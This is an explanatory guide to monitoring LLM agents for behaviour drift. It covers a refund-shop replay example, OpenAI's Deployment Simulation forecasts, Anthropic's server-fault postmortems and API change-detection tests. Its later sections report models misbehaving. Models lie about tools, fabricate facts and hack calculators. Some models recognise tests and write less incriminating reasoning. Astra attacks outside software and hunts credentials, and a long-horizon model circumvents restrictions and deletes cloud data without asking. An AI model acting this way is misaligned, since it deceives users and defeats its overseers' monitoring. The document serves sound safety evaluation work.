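The shop can find out why a case changed by swapping one component at a time, running the old prompt with the new model and the new prompt with the old model. The guide also recommends comparing how often the agent takes each action at each step, before and after the change. The earliest step that differs is the best place to start, since later differences may follow from it. For example, if the new agent looks up the refund history less often, that may explain why it approves more repeat claims.

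After accepting a new version, the shop should keep the old baseline. Five releases could each raise the approval rate by 2 points and pass a 3-point limit, yet together they would raise it by 10. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its own limits don't rule out this kind of accumulation. Comparing each release with both the previous version and the original March decisions would reveal it.

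## Replaying 1.3 million conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

The refund shop replays old requests to see which decisions a new version would change. OpenAI uses the same idea to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after its release, and then measures how often it did. It published the method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports how the method performed on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

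### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2. In each one, keep the prefix up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it, including GPT-5.2's answer.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
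4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, the rate of a behaviour in the replay estimates its rate in ordinary use. Most safety tests can't provide this estimate because their designers choose difficult or dangerous prompts. A model that fails 5% of those prompts may fail far less often with real users.

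The last step makes the method a check on deployed behaviour, since the earlier steps only compare two models on old conversations. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the researchers can compare the forecast rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the live rate. If the two are far apart, either the replay misrepresented the model, users are bringing different requests, or the system in use differs from the one OpenAI tested.

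### What the researchers measured

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation. For the nine behaviour categories, it also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

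The 1.3 million conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and software removed identifying details. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, over two weeks in March 2026, and the researchers used them to measure the actual rates and check the forecast for that model.

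The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. These forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model. The team made all its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

### Predicting the direction of a change

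The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over the three releases, the actual rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

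Three of the six misses by the older test, Challenging Prompts, were ties. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it couldn't show the direction of change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older test 9 times, neither far from chance. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got all four large changes right and the older test got two.

The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes across all 20 categories. However, the researchers used the actual rates to identify which changes were large. Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which changes will be large, so they can't tell which forecasts deserve the most trust.

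Across the three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecast has a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, but using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

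### Where the forecast failed

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
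| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

To compare the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty. If p is the forecast rate and r the actual rate, the penalty is

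−[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals r. The simulation had a lower penalty than reusing the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either. The researchers reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and 66% of the combinations gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation (a p-value of 0.66). The test gives no evidence that the simulation was better overall than reusing the old rates.

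Errors on common behaviours affect this score the most. The simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools almost exactly offset its failure in forecasting fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the old rates as a forecast. The simulation was closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. But dividing the categories this way helps the simulation, because the old rates are by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the 11 categories with large changes.

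The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the actual rates, the team found a programming error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had made the no-change assumption look worse. Before the corrections, the p-values were 0.006 for the comparison with Challenging Prompts and 0.20 for the comparison with the no-change assumption. The researchers report the results from before and after the corrections, and no longer treat the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed.

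The largest error was in *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this behaviour would almost disappear, falling to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead, its rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Calculator hacking is also the audit's one success. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they examined in hindsight.

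For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The team calculated that this rules out new misbehaviour at rates above about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, but one earlier success isn't enough to establish that.

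### Separating replay errors from changes in traffic

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This gives three rates to compare:

| Comparison | What differs | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 live | The environment | Replay software, settings or tools |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The prefixes | Users' requests, and the earlier replies in each conversation |
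| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 live | Both | The full forecast error |

The full error is the product of the other two:

forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ actual)

Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the self-replay gives 25 and the actual rate is 50. The forecast is 0.8 times the self-replay rate, which is 0.5 times the actual rate, so most of the shortfall comes from the replay environment. The two errors can also cancel. With a forecast of 50, a self-replay rate of 100 and an actual rate of 50, the forecast is correct even though each error is a factor of two.

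For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with software other than what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Errors like this should be easier to fix than those caused by a change in what users ask.

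The refund shop could use the same control. Suppose its replay of old requests forecasts an approval rate of 77%, but the live rate after the switch is 70%. The shop then replays the new requests through the new version. If this also gives 70%, the requests have changed. If it gives 77%, the replay differs from the live system, perhaps in a tool or a line of the prompt. A noise floor can't reveal this kind of fault, because both runs used to measure the noise floor take place in the replay environment and share its errors.

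The shop can run this check on the new version only after the switch. Before that, it can replay the old version on its own cases and compare the result with the new version's replay. Replay underestimated harassment in both models. It gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose actual rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, whose actual rate was 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would therefore suggest a large improvement. Comparing the two replays removes this false improvement but still misses the actual rise.

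### Variation within one deployment

Rates also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within each deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. The change between models was larger only among the categories that varied most.

Some of this may be drift in the agent version, since OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings during a deployment. The rest could come from users, for example when students return to school. The researchers drew their prefixes from long periods, but because of this result, they suggest using the most recent conversations instead.

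The result also matters for setting alarms. Suppose misreported tool use varies between 60 and 90 per 100,000 from week to week. An alarm set to trigger at 1.5 times the rate of a single quiet week would go off without any new problem. A threshold based on many ordinary weeks would avoid these false alarms but miss changes that stay within the usual range. Replaying a fixed set of prefixes can help find those changes.

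Rare behaviour adds sampling noise. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000 and a team grades 100,000 replies a week, the weekly count will be between 2 and 9 about nine times out of ten, so a rise from 3 cases to 6 would be no reason for alarm.

### Replaying coding agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chat model because its tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses.

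The researchers took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, while it ran on GPT-5.4. They replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. All the tasks came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code, so the sample may not represent the rest. The model imitating the tools had four aids:

- The original run, so that a repeated call could get the same result, including failures such as a lost connection.
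- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

This approach keeps a replay going when the agent makes an unrecorded call, but an invented response can cause a false flip. If the imitating model made up three earlier refunds for a customer, the refund agent might refuse a new one because of them. Marking any decision that depended on an invented response would be sensible.

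To test how realistic the runs were, the researchers showed a judge model the start of each task with two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time in runs without the aids and 49.5% of the time in runs with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even if a judge can't tell the endings apart, the tools' responses may be wrong, since a made-up file can look as convincing as a real one. A stronger judge may also detect more differences. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for a later release, the simulated run won 42% of the time, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report.

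The rates of misbehaviour are more direct evidence. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on the model's own coding tasks, the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The replays of GPT-5.5 showed more misbehaviour in most categories, which served as a forecast for its use inside the company.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2:

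| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

On all three measures, replays were much closer to real use than conventional tests were. The tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions. Replays start from real messages and mostly lack such clues.

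The evidence for newer agents is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of internal coding tasks with Astra, a model released in September. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate in the original runs was 0.76%, but those runs came from a mixture of other models. Astra may have noticed something artificial about the replay, or it may mention tests more often in all settings.

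OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's comparison, in which Astra's simulated runs won 42.6% of the time. That comparison shows whether GPT-5.6 Sol can tell two finished runs apart, but not what Astra noticed while it was working. Comparing Astra's replays with its own real runs on similar tasks would be a better test. OpenAI does report almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and monitoring in real and simulated use, which suggests that the problem may be limited.

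### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but in July it reported that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. The changes may have made later forecasts more accurate, but they prevented the check in the fifth step. Keeping the old replay software and graders until after the release would have made that check possible.

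For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared replays of the new model with replays of GPT-5.5, which removes some of the environment's bias. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also forecast that the new model would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these changes may be false alarms.

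To check the replay environment, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sampling noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by noise.

Replays of coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real use of the model inside the company, it found increases of similar size.

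The September forecasts pointed the other way. OpenAI replayed the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and with each new model, and counted flags for this serious kind of behaviour:

| New model | Tasks | Serious flags, GPT-5.6 Sol | Serious flags, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 73 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 66 | 42 |

Astra's result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two models were never flagged on the same task, McNemar's formula would give (73 − 34)² ÷ (73 + 34) = 14.2, for a p-value below 0.001. Any overlap would strengthen the result. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which may not hold if many came from the same projects.

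A more serious doubt is that some of the fall in flags may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see. The graders judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Excluding every task on which either model mentioned a test still left Astra with about 57% fewer serious flags, but the models may have recognised some tests without writing it down.

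Some categories moved in the opposite direction from the totals. Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and GPT-6 Sol received more for moving data where it shouldn't go. A company that worries mainly about stolen credentials could consider Astra a step backwards.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so the company tested whether public data could replace them. It used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with replies from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

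Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared about as often in the WildChat replays as in real use, although the conversations were recorded long before that model existed. This shows that old prefixes can elicit new behaviour when an ordinary situation triggers it.

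However, individual forecasts could be far off. Sheahan and Carroll needed a range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of them. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and they rarely involved the long tasks that agents now handle.

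Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, where a grader often needs the reasoning to know that the model had doubts.

Public prefixes also make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with artificial conversations, and the replay and Petri rankings of those models were nearly identical. GPT-5.4 may be biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Outsiders also lack the live conversations needed for the fifth step, so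 they depend on the developer to publish the actual rates.

### What old conversations do not elicit

The simulation stops after one turn, so it leaves out whatever follows. A real user might rephrase a refused request or press further after a hesitant response. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. For agents, a single turn can already contain hundreds of tool calls, so the replay mainly leaves out the user's reaction.

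Rare failures are a firmer limit on replay. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI could replay a larger share of risky conversations and then adjust the results for the oversampling, as the refund shop does with large refunds. But this works only if someone knows which conversations are risky.

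Deliberately difficult tests can create situations that rarely occur in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI. An employee's request to fix a program would seldom create that opportunity. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rate in real use could differ.

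Old prefixes are least useful when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

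OpenAI doesn't name the evaluations that missed this, so the account isn't direct evidence against Deployment Simulation. It does show that older records would lack situations the previous model never reached. If that model gave up after ten minutes, its records contain nothing that arises after an hour of trying. To test those situations, the new model would have to reach them during the replay, and the simulated tools would have to stay realistic for the full hour.

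OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions. With the new safeguards in place, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

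OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, which would leave the monitor with nothing to detect. A developer can test detection alone by giving the monitor the recorded run, just as Chronicle gives a repaired tool a recorded order. The developer still needs live reruns to see what the model does after the monitor intervenes.

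## Hosted models that change without notice

The refund shop's agent could start making different decisions even if the shop left its code, prompt and rules unchanged, because the provider can change a hosted model or the servers that run it. In August and September 2025, three server faults lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate whether a customer could have noticed the drop.

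### The faults of August 2025

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
| Corruption: answers contained tokens that hardly ever fit the context | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
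| Token selection: the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across servers. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

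Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The scores were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. A customer that keeps its own decision records can help by sending the provider a failing case.

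Customers learned the details late. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a status notice that mentioned "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the figures of 0.8% and 16% on 17 September, the day it closed the incident.

### Would a daily replay have caught them?

Suppose the shop uses Sonnet 4 and replays 200 fixed cases a day, each needing one request. If 0.8% of requests go astray independently, the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 1 − 0.992^200, or 80%. But meeting the fault isn't the same as detecting it. With a noise floor of 6%, the shop sees about 12 flips on an ordinary day, and chance alone moves that number by three or four. Suppose misrouting raises a case's chance of flipping from 6% to 26%:

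| Share misrouted | Misrouted cases per day | Extra flips per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 16% | 32 | 6.4 |

Over the 24 days before the traffic change, the replay would have produced about 8 extra flips on top of 288 ordinary ones, far too few to notice. A full day at a 16% share would have raised the daily total from 12 to about 18, which is borderline, but the share was that high for only an hour. Replaying 2,000 cases a day would have made a sustained 16% obvious, but the extra flips in the first 24 days would still have been too few to notice.

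Sticky routing makes the result depend on how the shop sends its cases. If all 200 went through one session, and so to one server, the whole replay would have had a 0.8% chance each day of landing on a wrong server, or about 18% over the 24 days. On such a day the flips would have jumped to about 52, then returned to normal the next day, and the shop might have dismissed the jump as a glitch. It is better to open a new session for each case and spread the cases over the day. The replay should also use the same account and platform as the live agent, since a clean result on Bedrock would have been little evidence about Anthropic's own service.

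Counting flips is a poor way to detect the corruption fault. The fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code, but an agent could still reach its usual decision afterwards. A check for unexpected characters raises almost no false alarms, so one hit is enough to start an investigation. The shop would have replayed 1,800 cases in the nine days that the fault affected Sonnet 4, which gives a 95% chance of at least one hit if the fault corrupted one answer in 600. The shop can also run the check on every live answer with almost no extra computation, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

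The token-selection fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Because batch size varies with server load, a replay run at a quiet hour could have missed the fault. The best cases for finding it are those the agent always decides the same way. If the agent approved a refund in all 50 trial runs and now refuses it, something has probably gone wrong, whereas a changed decision in a borderline case is weak evidence of a fault. Without knowing how often the fault occurred, nobody can say how many such cases the shop would have needed to detect it.

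### The 2026 faults outside the model

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in its own products, including the Claude Agent SDK, a package that other companies use to build agents. The service customers use to call the models directly was unaffected. A shop whose agent was built on the package could therefore have seen drift even though the model stayed the same.

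| Change | Dates | What a daily replay through the package could show |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter reasoning and faster answers at once; flips only if the cases are hard enough |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, unless the replay includes the pause |
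| Instruction to keep most final answers within 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers at once; any effect on decisions only with many cases |

Even a larger replay set can't catch the deletion fault if it leaves out the pauses between messages. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break, but the software kept deleting it for the rest of the session. A customer who goes to lunch halfway through a refund request could trigger the fault, but replaying the same messages in seconds would not. The shop would need to record when each message arrived and reproduce the pauses in at least some cases. It might have noticed the fault earlier from its bills, because the deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored computation. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

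The length instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By the earlier formula, the shop would need about 800 cases to detect a 3-point shift in its approval rate if 9% of decisions flipped. Tracking the length of answers would have revealed the instruction on the first day.

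### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and drew wide attention to research on changing hosted models. Both models had improved on some tasks and become substantially worse on others. Because these were openly different releases, the study showed how much an update can change a model's behavior, but it did not show that OpenAI had secretly changed a fixed version.

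The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. That version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the test counted those answers as failures even if the code was correct.

Another result concerned prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. According to TechTalks' summary of their check in *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Accuracy collapsed because the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The decline disappeared on 500 composite numbers, and neither version seemed to be working out the answer.

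The critics accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of lost capability but noted that users might need slightly different prompts to get the same results. A change in behaviour alone is still a problem for a business whose software can't read the new format. The distinction between behaviour and capability also affects how the shop builds its replay set. If every case deserves approval, the shop can't tell an agent that has started refusing everything from one that has lost its judgement, so the set also needs cases that deserve refusal.

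### Comparing two samples of answers

The 2023 study scored answers as right or wrong, but outsiders can detect subtler changes by sampling many answers to the same prompts on two dates and testing whether both samples could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) established this approach for language models in *Model Equality Testing*.

Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It does this for pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and pairs with one of each. Then it calculates

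(average match among old answers) + (average match among new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

Suppose old answers match each other at 40% of positions, new answers match each other at 44%, and old answers match new ones at 36%. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives 40 + 44 − (2 × 36) = 12 points. This result would be close to zero if nothing had changed. To test whether 12 could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two dates and recalculates the result. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least 12.

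This is closely related to the noise correction for the refund agent. If the test compares decisions instead of characters, the shop's old version matches itself in 94% of cases, the new version matches itself in 95%, and the two match each other in 91%. The formula gives 94 + 95 − 2 × 91 = 7 points, twice the corrected difference of 3.5 points.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models whose numbers were stored less precisely to save money or whose text carried a hidden watermark. It also detected more than half of the models given a little extra training, even when that training was on code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

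Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than $1. Closed models such as Claude have no published weights, but the shop can compare the service's current answers with earlier ones if it collected enough before the change.

### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

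Repeating a $1 test every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by using the log probabilities that some services return with each token. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of batching and hardware differences, so the test compares averages over several requests.

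The team also developed a method for services that return only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost tied for most likely. To find these prompts, the team sends random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the answers stops appearing. Each check then needs only five prompts, sent three times each.

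Both studies measured how accurately the tests detect small, deliberate changes to open models. The score in the table is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What it compares | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
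| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of answers to five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three scores come from the 2025 study and the last from a larger set of models in 2026, so small differences between them mean little. The methods differ much more clearly in cost. Another method from 2025, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. But according to *DiFR* (2025), it compares that answer with about 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs, so it can't be used on closed models.

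Each cheap method works for only some services. In 2025, 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. Border inputs were found for up to 78% of 131 services, but that method fails if a service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

Both methods found changes in live services that providers had not explained. The probability test ran on 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all involved open models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services. The researchers had asked providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The border-input method ran on 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different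 model.

Both projects set strict thresholds because these checks run so often that false alarms would accumulate, as with the shop's weekly tests. The probability test required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and the border-input test required a change to last at least four days. These thresholds are better suited to detecting permanent model replacements than brief faults.

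### Tool choices and partial faults

An agent's tool calls can also help identify its model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model tasks with several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which tool it chooses. A full test repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times and costs less than $1. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different open models and raised no false alarms when comparing 36 models with themselves.

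It was also less sensitive to hidden instructions that a provider adds to the prompt. In 15 trials with the same model but a different system message, it reported a change once and Model Equality Testing reported one ten times. Wang and colleagues count all of these as false alarms because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. For the refund shop, a hidden instruction is a real change to the agent version, so some of those alarms would be useful.

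All of these tests have difficulty with faults that affect only part of the traffic. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for half of the requests, their test detected no change, because the test statistic is a squared difference. If a share f of requests goes to another model, the average answer moves by f times the full difference, and the statistic is f² times its full size. At 50%, that is 25% of its full size. At 16%, the share affected in Anthropic's worst hour, it is 2.6%, and at 0.8% it is less than 0.01%.

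Border inputs have the same weakness, because both tied answers keep appearing as long as most requests reach the unchanged servers. The probability test averages over 24 hourly requests, and if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, there is only an 18% chance that any of those 24 is affected. The test could also miss a fault like the token-selection one if the service calculates the reported probabilities before the faulty step.

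### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from one of these tests is evidence that the service's outputs have changed. The cause could be a new model, a hidden instruction or new server software, and the probability test can't distinguish between them. The change may also be trivial. On one service, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

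The size of a change also doesn't show whether the agent's decisions have become worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two services' answers and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Two services can give very different wrong answers and score equally badly, and a small change in wording could reverse a borderline refund decision.

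The shop can use a cheap hourly test to decide when to run its full replay. To correct for noise, it needs two decisions per case stored before the alarm. If the corrected difference is close to zero, the shop can keep the agent running. If decisions have shifted, someone has to check whether the changed decisions are mistakes.

The daily replay is still worth running when a test of the model finds no change. In spring 2026, a test that called Claude directly would have correctly found no change, even though agents built on Anthropic's package were losing track of their own reasoning.

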